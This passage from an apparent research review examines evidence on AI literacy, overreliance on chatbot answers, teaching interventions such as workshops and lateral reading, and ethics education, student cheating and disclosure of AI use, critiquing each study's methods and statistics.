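These gaps depend heavily on how often the AI was wrong, so they don't establish that AI users generally overestimate themselves by a fixed amount. If the film AI had been right three quarters of the time and people had followed it just as readily, their average confidence of about 76 would have been roughly accurate. However, the experiments show that receiving an answer can make people much more confident even when it makes them less accurate. Someone who uses AI every day could easily come to rate their own skill highly because of that confidence.

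### Does higher AI literacy go with less reliance?

Hossain's survey of 382 undergraduates suggests that AI literacy has more to do with how people rely on AI than with how much they rely on it. Hossain asked the students about their writing habits and sorted them into four groups by the approach they identified with most.

| Group | Typical use of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategic** | Deliberate use, with checks on the output | 34.3% |
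| **Instrumental** | Specific tasks, such as rephrasing sentences | 30.9% |
| **Dialogic** | Developing ideas in a back-and-forth exchange | 30.4% |
| **Dependent** | Handing over the writing, with little revision | 4.5% |

Students who rated their AI literacy higher were more likely to be in the strategic group than in any other group. With each additional point on the seven-point literacy scale, the odds of being dependent rather than strategic were about one-ninth as high. This compares students with similar past exposure to AI and similar beliefs about its value.

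The real difference is probably smaller. The literacy score appears to be the average of two parts, one for knowledge and skills and one for past exposure. Among students with the same exposure, a one-point difference in the average requires a two-point difference in knowledge and skills. Students who scored one point higher on knowledge and skills would then have about a third of the odds of being in the dependent group (√0.11 ≈ 0.33). This estimate is also imprecise because the dependent group had only 17 students.

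The amount of reliance followed a different pattern. At first, students one standard deviation higher in self-rated literacy were about half a standard deviation higher in reliance. When Hossain added past exposure to the model, this link became statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the final model, only past exposure and the belief that AI was valuable and easy to use well still predicted the amount of reliance. Students who have used AI a lot may both rate themselves as more literate and rely on it more.

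Hossain's measure of how much students rely on AI is unusual, though. It averages all 20 questions about reliance, including whether students verify facts in AI-generated text, so a student who checks more gets a higher reliance score. The measure mostly reflects how involved students are with AI and can't show how often they accept wrong output.

The result for the four groups is also partly circular, because students who say they can detect errors will naturally say that they check for them, and Hossain didn't test whether they could do either. About 13% of the students who answered an open question said they refused to use AI on principle. The questionnaire tended to classify such students as strategic users with low use, so some of the most "careful users" may hardly have used AI at all.

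The wording of self-report questions can reverse a result. Strategic users rated the quality of their writing at an average of 2.4 out of 7, and dependent users at 5.2. But the questions asked whether students used AI to achieve quality, originality and so on, so students who did this work themselves had to give low ratings. Hossain rightly warns against concluding that strategic users write worse.

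The same kind of wording helps explain an apparently paradoxical result in *From enhancement to over-reliance* (Gao, Sun and Khan, 2026). The paper surveyed university students in China three times, a month apart, and 623 completed all three rounds. Students who reported more "effective AI use" also reported more "over-reliance" (standardised coefficient 0.612). Gao and colleagues conclude that students who use AI most productively run the greatest risk of becoming dependent on it.

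But the questions about effective use covered only what students used AI for, such as organising information or improving their writing, and not whether it worked. The questions about over-reliance, such as whether students found academic work difficult without AI, measured dependence rather than the acceptance of wrong answers. A more modest reading is that students who use AI for more purposes also feel more dependent on it, which would not be a paradox.

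Although the study had three rounds, the researchers measured over-reliance only in the last one and appear to have measured effective use only once. The result therefore compares students with one another and can't show that any student's dependence grew as their use became more effective.

Students in this survey who rated their AI literacy higher also tended to report more checking, more use and more dependence. This may be partly because some people agree with most statements on a questionnaire. Agreeing with a statement raised the score on all of these topics, so this habit alone would make the scores rise together.

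The statistics also have problems. Gao and colleagues write that students who prefer multitasking benefit less from effective AI use, but the coefficient they report is positive, which would mean that these students benefit more.

AI literacy might also limit the harm from dependence without reducing dependence itself. Wei and Wang (2026) surveyed medical students in three rounds for *Association between generative AI dependence and medical students’ clinical reasoning*. Students who reported more dependence on AI in the first round were less inclined towards critical thinking in the second and reported weaker diagnostic thinking in the third. The link between dependence and critical thinking was weaker among students with higher AI literacy.

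This fits the idea that a student who understands AI can hand over some work and still question the result. But Wei and Wang relied on self-reports. Even their measure of clinical reasoning was a questionnaire about how students think, not a test of whether they reached the right diagnosis. A confident student might have rated themselves highly on literacy, critical thinking and diagnosis.

Yazan and colleagues observed people's decisions in two experiments, and the results were less consistent. In one, people who rated their knowledge of AI higher were better at resisting a chatbot that was wrong. In the other, where there was no right answer, people who rated their knowledge higher followed the assistant more. Both experiments used participants' own ratings, which Liu and colleagues' results suggest are a poor substitute for a test.

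Liu and colleagues tested literacy, and students with higher scores found more flaws in AI output. But both outputs were flawed, and the task was to identify the error, so students knew there was one to find. Engineers at work get no such warning, and a student who is excellent at explaining a known error might still accept the same error when nobody asks them to look for it. Measuring overreliance would require giving students a mixture of right and wrong AI answers without telling them which were wrong, and counting how many of each they accepted.

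## Does teaching people about AI improve their judgement of its output?

Teaching can change how people question a chatbot and how easily it persuades them. There is much less evidence that teaching helps them tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, mainly because researchers have seldom tested this. The studies that reported the largest gains usually measured other outcomes.

### Large gains in AI literacy scores

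*The Effects of K‐12 Artificial Intelligence Education in Enhancing AI Literacy* (2026), a meta-analysis, combined 57 results from 16 articles about AI classes in schools. On average, the classes raised pupils' AI literacy by 0.89 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.24). If scores follow a bell curve, that gain would lift an average pupil above about 81% of pupils who hadn't taken a class. An earlier review of 64 Korean studies, *Meta-analysis on effects of artificial intelligence education in K-12 South Korean classrooms*, reported almost the same figure.

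These effects are large for education, but they don't show what the pupils got better at. Gu and Ericson (2025), in *AI Literacy in K-12 and Higher Education*, point out that researchers use "AI literacy" for lessons that differ in their aims, school settings and the kinds of AI they cover. A class that trains a program to sort photographs and a class that fact-checks a chatbot could both count, though only the second practises judging AI output.

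In a review of 39 studies of university students, Jeffrey Jones of Oregon Health & Science University found that researchers mostly measured AI literacy by self-report and rarely used objective tests. If the school studies also relied mostly on self-report, part of the 0.89 may be a gain in confidence. Among Liu and colleagues' engineering students, confidence was almost unrelated to how well they found flaws in AI output.

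The 2026 meta-analysis found no significant differences by school level, year or type of publication, and concluded that AI classes have consistently positive effects in different contexts. Sixteen articles are too few to support that conclusion, because some kinds of class could work much better than others without the difference being statistically significant in so small a sample.

### A 13-week course

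Some university teachers think that a short lesson can't teach people to check AI properly. Gogovi (2026), in *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research*, describes a 13-week course at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania, open to students of any subject. It meets once a week for two hours and 40 minutes, or about 35 hours in total, and much of each session is practical work. Students learn to review research literature with the help of AI in four stages:

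1. They read and evaluate individual papers.
2. They sort a collection of papers into categories and check that the categories make sense.
3. They identify questions that the research hasn't answered.
4. They write a complete literature review.

Each stage builds on work from the previous one, so a mistake a student misses in an early reading log can reappear in the final review. Students must also state how they used AI, and explain and defend every claim they submit, whatever part AI played in it.

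Students check every reference that a general chatbot produces from memory, because Gogovi puts the rate of errors in the details of such references at 30% to 50%. They check a 25% sample when a tool such as Elicit extracts information from papers it has access to.

The second rule saves a lot of time, but it can't catch every error. Suppose a tool extracts 100 facts and gets five wrong. A random check of 25 facts has about a 77% chance of finding at least one error, which would warn the student that the tool isn't fully reliable. But on average it would find only one or two of the five, so a student who corrected only those would leave the rest in the review.

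Gogovi surveyed the students before and after the first run of the course in spring 2026. Their confidence in detecting hallucinations rose by 1.45 standard deviations, in using AI responsibly by 1.33, and in crediting AI's contribution by 2.40. Students who have spent 35 hours on a skill will usually feel more confident in it, so these gains don't show that the students detected more hallucinations. A simple test would be to ask students to tell real references from invented ones in the first week, and again with a new list in the last.

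### A two-hour workshop in a French school

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop for pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French middle school. Two days later, they measured what the pupils did with a chatbot.

The workshop covered how language models generate text and why a fluent answer can be wrong or incomplete. The class discussed common problems in AI answers, and then small groups practised with a chatbot. Each group received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer, and tried it. If the answer fell short, they rewrote the prompt or continued the conversation. None of these exercises used the science problems from the later test.

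For the test, pupils had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. The problems came from the set used in Abdelghani and colleagues' earlier study of French pupils, and each again had a suggested prompt. Three prompts were complete, and three left out information that the chatbot needed. An incomplete prompt might ask why a bottle had cracked without mentioning that it was full of water and in a freezer.

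Nobody told the pupils that some of the suggested prompts were poor. They could use the suggested prompt or write their own, judge whether the reply was correct, ask follow-up questions, and then write a final answer in their own words. The table compares the 76 pupils who had attended the workshop with 40 who hadn't.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| **Used the suggested prompt when it was complete** | 74.4% | 79.2% |
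| **Used the suggested prompt when it was poor** | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| **Asked a follow-up question after using a poor prompt** | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| **Average score for final answers, out of 20** | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The biggest change was in follow-up questions. Multiplying the figures gives a rough estimate that pupils used a poor prompt and then asked no follow-up questions 48% of the time without the workshop and 21% of the time with it.

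It is less certain that the workshop helped pupils recognise poor prompts. Pupils who attended used fewer of the suggested prompts, both good and poor. The drop was statistically significant only for the poor prompts, but the two drops didn't differ significantly from each other. Clerc and colleagues also calculated d′, a measure of how well pupils told good prompts from poor ones. It was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The workshop may simply have made pupils more willing to write their own prompts.

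Pupils who attended the workshop had apparently also become better at writing prompts. Pupils who had not attended scored about four points lower on average when they replaced a complete prompt with their own than when they kept it, presumably because they left out something the chatbot needed. Those who had attended could replace complete prompts without that loss.

The workshop also made pupils' judgements of whether the chatbot's replies were correct depend more on whether the prompt had been complete. Clerc and colleagues take this as a sign of more accurate judgement. That is a reasonable reading, but they didn't collect the conversations, to protect pupils' privacy, so they couldn't compare each judgement with the reply the pupil had received. A pupil could have learned that vague questions get bad answers and marked a reply down for that reason, without finding anything wrong in it.

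Final scores rose by only about one point out of 20. Another model, GPT-4o, marked the answers. The researchers had first compared its marks with those of human markers on about a tenth of the material. Pupils could use the chatbot throughout the test, so the higher scores don't show that they had learned more science.

Self-ratings would have shown almost none of this. Before the test, pupils filled in one questionnaire about AI, including how much they trusted it and how useful they found it, and another about how they monitor their own thinking. The correlations with their final scores were 0.01 and 0.04. The workshop barely changed their answers about AI, although it changed what they did. The AI questionnaire covered attitudes more than skill, so its lack of correlation with the scores is less surprising.

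### How much the workshop study can show

Clerc and colleagues had to assign whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable instead of assigning pupils at random, so one group may already have been better at science or had a better science teacher. The groups gave similar answers about AI beforehand, but the researchers didn't measure how good they were at science. Their main analysis accounted for each pupil solving several problems, but not for similarities between pupils in the same class. If classes differed much, the results are less certain than they appear from the statistics.

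The study also lost many pupils. Of the 162 who started, 27 attended the workshop but missed the test, and another 19 didn't complete all six problems. Pupils without the workshop had only one session to attend, so they couldn't drop out between sessions. If the 27 absentees were less conscientious than their classmates, the remaining workshop group would have looked better even if the workshop had no effect.

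Neither the workshop nor the test covered checking facts against outside sources. A pupil could reject the poor prompts, ask sensible follow-up questions and still accept a false date if the chatbot repeated it. The study shows that a short workshop probably changes how pupils question a chatbot two days later, but it doesn't measure overreliance.

### A text that took four minutes to read

Puppart and Aru (2025) did measure overreliance in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, with much less encouraging results. They gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight mathematics puzzles, each with a screenshot of a real ChatGPT answer below it. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong.

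In one puzzle, Tiit thinks his clock is five minutes fast and believes the time is 12:00. His clock must therefore show 12:05, but ChatGPT began with 11:55 and got the rest wrong too. Students either used ChatGPT's answer or rejected it and chose from four others. They had no time limit.

Before the puzzles, 19 randomly chosen students read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. They spent an average of 4.3 minutes on it. The other 17 read only the general introduction, which took them just under a minute.

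| | Full text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted wrong answers (overreliance)** | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| **Rejected right answers (underreliance)** | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| **Accepted right or rejected wrong answers** | 57.2% | 62.5% |

Half of the answers were right, so the last row can be calculated from the other two. Students who read the full text made slightly fewer good decisions because they rejected many more right answers. This rise in underreliance was statistically significant, but the fall in overreliance was not.

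These results are too imprecise to support the claim that the text "does not reduce" overreliance. The 95% confidence interval for the change in overreliance, calculated from the variation that Puppart and Aru report, runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13, so the text could have helped substantially, had no effect, or done some harm. The increase in underreliance is also imprecise, with an interval from about 2 to 33 points.

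Puppart and Aru doubt that the text simply put students off ChatGPT, because a general aversion should have reduced overreliance as well. But overreliance did fall by seven points in their sample, and with only 36 students they can't rule out that the text caused this. Students who took longer over their decisions also accepted fewer answers, both wrong and right, and general suspicion would produce all of these results.

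Other research suggests that suspicion alone doesn't help. Peters and Scharlau had people classify geometric shapes using advice from an AI that got worse during the experiment. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse, according to TRR 318, the German research centre where they carried out the study.

Some short texts have done better, however, and Puppart and Aru cite two examples. A five-minute text on AI by Morrill and Noetel reduced both overreliance and underreliance. In an experiment by Chiang and Yin, a brief warning that an AI did worse on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance. That warning told people when to doubt the AI, which may be more useful than knowing that it sometimes makes mistakes. Both experiments used simulated AI systems, and people may react differently to a chatbot they already know.

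### Why the two school studies differ

Practice might be the explanation. The French pupils tried out prompts, saw poor replies and dealt with them, while the Estonian students only read about such problems. But the workshop also lasted nearly 30 times as long as the average student spent on the text, so the extra time might have helped regardless of how the pupils used it.

The two tests also required different skills. A pupil can find a gap in a prompt by comparing it with the problem on the sheet, but a student more or less has to solve the clock puzzle to find the mistake in ChatGPT's reasoning. A habit of asking follow-up questions doesn't help with a screenshot either. The French pupils might have accepted just as many wrong answers in the Estonian test.

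The Estonian test could not show whether the text's advice on writing prompts helped, because students had no chance to write any. They may also have learned little about AI's limitations, since they were no more likely than the other group to say that the text had informed them about these. Perhaps, at 18, they already knew about them.

Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning pupils to read or to practise for the same length of time, then giving everyone both kinds of test. If the pupils who practised did better on prompts but accepted as many wrong answers as those who read, practice would have improved their questions but not their judgement of the replies. The existing results are consistent with that possibility and with several others.

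### Playing the part of a model in training

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a more active way of explaining how AI works. The researchers randomly assigned 274 US adults either to watch an 11-minute video about the history of AI or to complete a tutorial in which they played the role of a language model being trained.

The player first chooses the most likely next word in a sentence, as a model does in pretraining. The player then copies example answers to questions. In the last stage, the player picks which of two acceptable answers would earn the higher reward. A wrong choice raises the player's "loss", the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The tutorial also covered stereotypes and showed how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

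Immediately afterwards, people who had done the tutorial rated their AI literacy at an average of 55.2 out of 70, compared with 51.4 for those who had watched the video. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots. The first asked for donations to Save the Children, the second tried to get money without naming a specific cause, and the third helped people choose a hotel while promoting "featured" ones.

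Across the three conversations, people who had done the tutorial had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than those in the video group. If half of the video group had been persuaded, for example, about 37% of the tutorial group would have been. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 65% lower odds.

The tutorial changed behaviour, but it reduced trust in AI by about as much as the video did, perhaps because both lessons covered AI's limitations. The tutorial's advantage would not have shown up in a survey of trust alone.

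This test measured resistance to persuasion and had no right or wrong answers. People who had done the tutorial were also less likely to donate to a real charity, even though donating to one isn't a mistake. Among those who agreed to pay, the tutorial group gave more to the charity than the video group did (an average of $72 against $63) and less to the chatbot without a cause ($43 against $61). Fan and colleagues see this as a sign that the tutorial made people more discerning, not just less generous. But these averages include only people who agreed to pay, so the random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison.

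People who had done the tutorial spent more time with the hotel assistant than the video group did and rated it as more ethical, so the tutorial did not make them hostile to every chatbot. It is unknown whether they would also be better at spotting a false claim, because the tutorial taught them about persuasion and the experiment then tested them on it in the same session.

### Four weeks of talking to an AI about fake news

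People might also learn from a chatbot that corrects their mistakes one at a time. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested this with adults in the US and UK who judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. Participants took part in three sessions over four weeks.

In each session, participants judged four items alone and then discussed them with a chatbot, which looked up the headline online and argued for the right verdict in up to nine exchanges. They then judged the same four items again, and then new ones without the chatbot. The researchers had left out six items that the chatbot had misclassified beforehand, so it was right about every item participants saw.

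Talking with the chatbot immediately raised people's accuracy on the items they discussed by an average of 21 percentage points. When they had first been wrong, they changed their minds in 81% of conversations.

None of this carried over to new items. Accuracy before talking to the chatbot was 6.8 points lower in week four than in the first session (95% confidence interval from 15.3 points lower to 1.7 higher). This decline could be due to chance, but the interval is consistent with a lasting improvement of at most 1.7 points. Accuracy on the new items that followed each conversation fell by 15.3 points over the same period, almost entirely because people increasingly took fake items to be real.

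Rani and colleagues suggest that using AI may damage people's ability to detect misinformation. The evidence for damage is weaker than the evidence that people learned nothing. The study had no group that judged the same kinds of item for four weeks without a chatbot, so boredom may explain some of the decline. The new items also came at the end of a 40-minute session, when people may have been tired, and their accuracy had partly recovered by the start of the next session. Only 67 of the 105 people who began remained in the analysis.

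The chatbot may also have been a poor teacher because its job was to convince people. In an exploratory analysis, participants did better on fake items before getting help if their conversations had included guiding questions (a correlation of 0.46), and worse if the chatbot had given away the answer at the start (−0.31). The researchers examined 21 conversational strategies, so a few noticeable correlations would turn up by chance. The chatbot may also have asked more guiding questions of people who were already doing well.

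Pupils in the French workshop had to decide for themselves whether a reply was good enough, whereas Rani and colleagues' participants received a verdict and the reasons for it. Other educators build guiding questions into the software or train people to recognise AI-made images by showing them examples, but neither approach teaches people how to look up whether a chatbot's claim is true.

### Lessons in lateral reading

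The French workshop left out one part of checking, lateral reading, which means looking up what independent sources say. Schools taught it for judging websites well before chatbots, and the early results were promising.

A 2023 Education Week article by one of the researchers involved summarised two school trials. In Lincoln, Nebraska, students whose own teachers had taught them lateral reading nearly doubled their ability to make wise choices compared with students in ordinary classes. In Canada, students used techniques such as lateral reading six times as often after seven hours of teaching. Even so, most students might still not check. If 5% did so before the lessons, a sixfold increase would leave 70% not checking afterwards.

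Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, taught lateral reading in a college civics course as part of a national programme in the United States. Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, collected 64 controlled experiments on teaching people to assess the credibility of sources, and lateral reading was one of the four approaches covered. So teachers have much more research to draw on for judging sources in general than for judging chatbots.

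A newer and much larger trial found only small effects. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports a randomised experiment with 2,666 adults, chosen to represent the population of Germany. One lesson taught people to use lateral reading to tell trustworthy news outlets from untrustworthy ones. Another taught them to search for a specific claim to check its credibility. Both lessons improved people's judgement, but some of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

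Two weeks later, judgement had improved in all the groups, so the improvement can't simply be credited to the lessons. Taking the test once may have been useful practice. The small effects don't necessarily contradict the school trials, because a brief lesson for the general public is very different from seven hours with a teacher. Lessons may also need repeating. *Althea* (2026), a paper about AI-assisted fact-checking, cites evidence that teaching improves how people evaluate sources but the effects fade without reinforcement.

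### Lateral reading for AI answers

Several organisations have adapted these lessons to AI. In the Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims*, students learn how chatbots produce information and then investigate a chatbot's claims by lateral reading. Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?*, a 60-minute lesson from Stanford University, applies the same method to chatbots and AI search engines.

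A worksheet, William & Mary's *Lateral Reading with AI* (2026), gives the most detailed instructions. It asks students to:

1. Write a question about a topic they are studying, and search for it on Google.
2. Copy a short extract from the AI summary into the first column of a table.
3. Open one of the sources cited in the summary, find the passage that the AI probably used, and copy it into the second column.
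4. Do the same with a second cited source.
5. Choose a search result that the AI summary didn't cite, to get a new perspective.

With the columns side by side, a student can see where the summary overstates its source or includes something that neither source mentions. The last step is a modest safeguard, but it takes students beyond the sources the AI chose for them.

These are lesson plans rather than trials, so they show what teachers can do but not how well it works. The results for websites give reason to expect some benefit, but those lessons often taught people to judge a single publisher, which is only part of checking a chatbot's answer. A student might also follow every step in class because the worksheet requires it, but never open a cited source at home. Ethical education tries to change that habit more directly by teaching students why they are responsible for what they hand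 in.

### How the results compare

The effects in the table below are on different scales, so a larger number doesn't mean a more effective lesson. Only Puppart and Aru counted how many right and wrong AI answers people accepted, and their study was the smallest.

| Intervention | Outcome measured | Result | Delay before testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **School AI classes**, 2026 meta-analysis | AI literacy scores | Up 0.89 standard deviations | Varied between studies |
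| **13-week university course**, Gogovi | Confidence in detecting hallucinations | Up 1.45 standard deviations | None (survey after the course) |
| **Two-hour workshop**, Clerc and colleagues | Use of poor prompts | 51.5%, against 66.7% without the workshop | Two days |
| | Follow-up questions after poor prompts | 59.2%, against 27.9% | Two days |
| **Four-minute text**, Puppart and Aru | Overreliance | 48.7%, against 55.9% (could be chance) | None |
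| | Underreliance | 36.8%, against 19.1% | None |
| **Role-playing tutorial**, Fan and colleagues | Odds of being persuaded by a chatbot | 42% lower | None |
| **Conversations about news**, Rani and colleagues | Accuracy with the chatbot's help | Up 21 points | None |
| | Accuracy on new items without help | Down 15 points between the first session and week four | Minutes after each conversation |
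| **Lateral reading or search lesson**, German trial | Telling credible from unreliable outlets or claims | Small gains, some indistinguishable from zero | Soon after, and again at two weeks |

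## Does ethical education change how people use AI-generated content?

There is little evidence that ethical education makes people check AI-generated content, though ethical reminders can reduce cheating during a test. Most studies measure only students' self-reported attitudes or habits. The trials that measured behaviour mainly measured cheating rather than whether people checked the content.

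### What ethics adds to skill

Ethical education gives people reasons to check AI-generated content. Those who submit work are responsible for all of it, including the sentences an AI wrote. They owe readers honest attribution, which means citing the evidence behind a claim and disclosing how they used AI. They should also consider whom a false claim could harm, such as the boy whom the CPS prosecutor decided to prosecute in a decision that cited a nonexistent ruling.

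Concern for others can change whether a check seems worthwhile. In the earlier example, a 10-minute check saved 15 minutes on average, 3 for the analyst and 12 for other people, so a selfish analyst would skip it. An analyst who gave other people's time at least 58% as much weight as their own would do it, because 3 + 0.58 × 12 is about 10. Ethical education could therefore, in principle, lead people to check more.

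### Why people who know better cut corners

Many students who use AI to create graded work already think it is wrong. In a YouGov poll reported in Times Higher Education's *Quarter of students ‘believe AI-assisted work will go undetected’*, 41% to 58% of students who had done this, depending on how they used AI, called that use unacceptable. Telling them the rule again may therefore do little to change their behaviour.

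In figures published by the higher education site Wonkhe (2026), 40% of AI users eligible for a bursary said deadlines and time pressure were a major factor in how they used AI, compared with 17% of other students.

Students may also think that everyone else is misusing AI. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, found that US undergraduates reported much more AI misuse by their peers than by themselves. The students may have under-reported their own misuse, overestimated their peers' misuse, or both. Either way, a student who believes that most classmates cheat may think that being honest puts them at a disadvantage.

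Students may also see AI help as a less serious form of cheating than help from a person. The computing students surveyed for *When Does It Become Cheating?* (2026) often classified help from a person as "serious cheating", but were more likely to call AI help "trivial cheating".

Psychologists use the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people excuse conduct they would otherwise consider wrong. Theoharakis, Mylonopoulos and Papadopoulou, in *AI's learning paradox*, report that moral disengagement was more strongly linked to misconduct among business students who were more engaged with AI. *Psychological Determinants of Academic Integrity in the Use of Generative AI* (2026) combines such influences in a model in which students weigh effort, risk and what their peers do, and then come up with a justification. Nobody has yet tested that model as a whole.

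### The Valencia study

In *Dissonance in the Algorithmic Era*, Kucukalic Ibrahimovic (2026) looked for a gap between what students know and what they do. The study included 59 communication and social sciences students at the Universidad Europea de Valencia in Spain. The journal published the article in February 2026 and a correction in March.

They first completed a questionnaire about data protection, digital health and the environmental effects of technology. Almost all (98%) identified ways to prevent identity theft, 95% recognised that antivirus software is important, and 83% knew to use secure Wi-Fi for sensitive transactions. Nearly 97% agreed that leaving out information about digital risks fails to protect vulnerable groups.

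Students then used generative AI and the design tool Genially to make interactive infographics on geopolitical subjects. Their grades depended partly on how well they found and verified documents. They submitted 25 infographics, some made alone and some in groups. All scored at least 7 out of 10, and almost all at least 9.

The same students did less well on a checklist about their own habits. They said they scanned files for malware only occasionally and mostly didn't work offline. Kucukalic Ibrahimovic writes in one place that they read privacy policies "at times" and in another that they "never" did.

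The students also discussed AI in an online forum, where they worried that it blends its sources into a "data porridge" in which nobody can trace the original authors, and that it could become a "disinformation weapon" in a crisis. They unanimously rejected replacing human judgement with AI and wanted to limit AI to supporting tasks, such as brainstorming.

Kucukalic Ibrahimovic calls this pattern "showcase digital competence", meaning that students perform well when a teacher supervises them but have careless habits otherwise. On this view, technical training does little good unless students' attitudes change too.

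### Did supervision make the difference?

To show that students behave well only under supervision, researchers would have to observe the same behaviour with and without it. The Valencia study instead compared verifying sources for an infographic with different behaviours, the private habits of scanning files and reading privacy policies. A student who never scans files could still trace every source at home. These private habits also don't involve checking AI content.

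The habits aren't clearly careless either. Antivirus software often scans files automatically, online design tools are hard to use offline, and few people have time to read every privacy policy.

The study also had no control group. The knowledge questionnaire came before the project, so the teaching can't explain the high scores. The 25 grades, some of them for group work, can't be matched to the habits of 59 individuals. Kucukalic Ibrahimovic also writes that the project fostered critical awareness in 95% of participants, but doesn't explain how this was measured.

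The study at least includes students who knew about safe practices and didn't follow them. People have little reason to invent unflattering answers, so these admissions are more believable than claims of good behavior would have been. It is still unknown whether students who verify sources for a grade stop doing so afterwards.

An episode at Brown University in 2026 gives a more direct comparison, although it concerns cheating. Roberto Serrano let students in an advanced economics course take their midterm at home. According to The Next Web's *‘We cannot choose to become idiots’*, they averaged 96, up from the usual 65 to 80, and 40 had perfect scores, even though the exam was harder than usual. The students may have differed from those in earlier classes, since there were 86 of them and Serrano had never taught more than 30. Even if most of them used AI, their answers were evidently right,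 so the episode can't show whether they would have caught an error.

### Trials that measured behaviour

*Can Theory-Informed Message Framing Drive Honest and Motivated Performance* (Mukherjee, Rohles and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 1,232 people that tested whether short messages reduce cheating. Participants saw one of 45 messages or none, then solved anagrams for money under a time limit. The messages were encouraging, not threatening. One began, "It's up to you how you tackle these challenges."

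| | No message | Message |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheated on no items** | 53% | 63% |
| **Cheated on some items** | 14% | 18% |
| **Cheated on every item** | 33% | 19% |

The messages drew on four psychological theories, but they all worked about equally well. Receiving a supportive message may therefore matter more than which values it appeals to. Mukherjee and colleagues measured cheating during the same task, so the experiment doesn't show that a message builds a lasting habit.

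Reminders have also worked in a classroom. Zhao and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned second-year students at a Chinese university to different versions of an unsupervised quiz. EdCentral reports that one version had no reminder and another described the academic honesty policy. Some questions were impossible to solve without cheating, so the researchers could detect cheating from the answers. Every type of reminder reduced cheating, according to *honor codes work* on the blog bemusings.

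But Alm, Button and colleagues (2026), in *Do academic honesty statements work?*, found no significant effect on exam performance, their stand-in for cheating, when they randomly assigned college students to read and acknowledge an honesty statement. This measure is less direct than Zhao's and could miss cheating that didn't raise anyone's marks. The result is a reason not to rely on such statements, but it doesn't prove that they never work.

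The trial that comes closest to testing AI ethics teaching took place in an introductory programming course at the University of Toronto Mississauga. In *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned students to one of four versions of an "Ethical Use of AI for Learning Lab", and 431 completed every stage. The first group read a two-sentence reminder to use AI as a tutor, not a shortcut. The second read comics with example prompts, and the third assembled prompts from multiple-choice options. The fourth also wrote each part of a prompt and received automated feedback.

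The researchers scored how well students could write prompts that help someone learn, for example by telling the AI what the learner didn't understand and asking it not to reveal the solution. Scores rose by 8 percentage points in the reminder group and by 51 in the group that practised writing. The gains persisted six weeks later, when students wrote a prompt on paper without access to AI. Final exam scores didn't differ between the groups.

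This is good evidence that practice teaches more than a reminder does. But the test measured what students could write when asked. Xiao and colleagues assessed what students did on their own with a single question about how often they had used AI for learning. The lab's title includes the word "ethical", but the trial did not measure honesty or whether students checked the AI's replies.

Other research provides even less evidence about behaviour. *A Scaffolded GenAI Lab in Early Undergraduate CS* (2025) reports that students didn't say they used AI more for homework after a lesson on it, but cautions that this isn't evidence about actual misconduct. *The Impact of Digital Safety Competence on Cognitive Competence* (Ma, Shek and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 159 students in Hong Kong, measured "AI ethics" with one statement about being aware of problems such as inaccuracy, which students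 could truthfully agree with even if they never checked anything.

### How many people disclose their use of AI

Disclosing AI use is a more specific norm than "use AI responsibly", so it is easier to measure whether people follow it. Many people don't. At King's Business School in London, Chahna Gonsalves found that 74% of students who had used AI didn't declare it, even though the declaration form was mandatory, according to QS Insights Magazine. Some may have been hiding it, but students may also misunderstand the rules or forget, according to a Loughborough University article. In the Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026), most students couldn't say whether their assessments permitted AI.

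Asking students a second time whether they used AI can greatly increase the number who say they did. In 2023–24, the London School of Economics required students on an operations management course to declare their AI use. *AI Use in Assessment in Management Courses* (Hoang, Schulte and Horozoglu, 2025) reports that 37 of 219 students (17%) initially said they had used it. In a second round, 55 of the 182 who had said no changed their answer, which raised the total to 42%. About 60% of those who declared AI use had therefore denied it at first. Some may not have thought of Grammarly, a writing tool, as AI.

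Researchers rarely disclose AI use in their publications either. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) found that about 70% of 5,114 journals had an AI policy, and nearly all of these policies required disclosure. Yet only 76 of 75,172 papers published since 2023, or 0.1%, disclosed using AI for writing. The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, but the estimated proportion of AI content in papers was about 40 times as high.

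That ratio is only a rough guide to how many authors broke a rule, because He and Bu searched the methods and acknowledgements sections, but a few journals collect disclosures in cover letters or submission forms. Two thirds of the disclosing papers appeared in journals with a policy. Since 70% of the journals had one, there is no sign that the policies made authors more likely to disclose.

In economics, *AI and the research assistant* (2026) found AI-use disclosures in about one in eight working papers whose prose resembled AI writing. Only about one in seven papers with disclosures had such prose, because most economists who disclosed AI use had used it on data or code. Authors also seem more willing to admit to editing with AI than to generating text with it. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) cites a small sample in which about 80% of disclosing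 authors reported proofreading or editing and only 3.5% reported generating text.

### Disclosure can reduce trust

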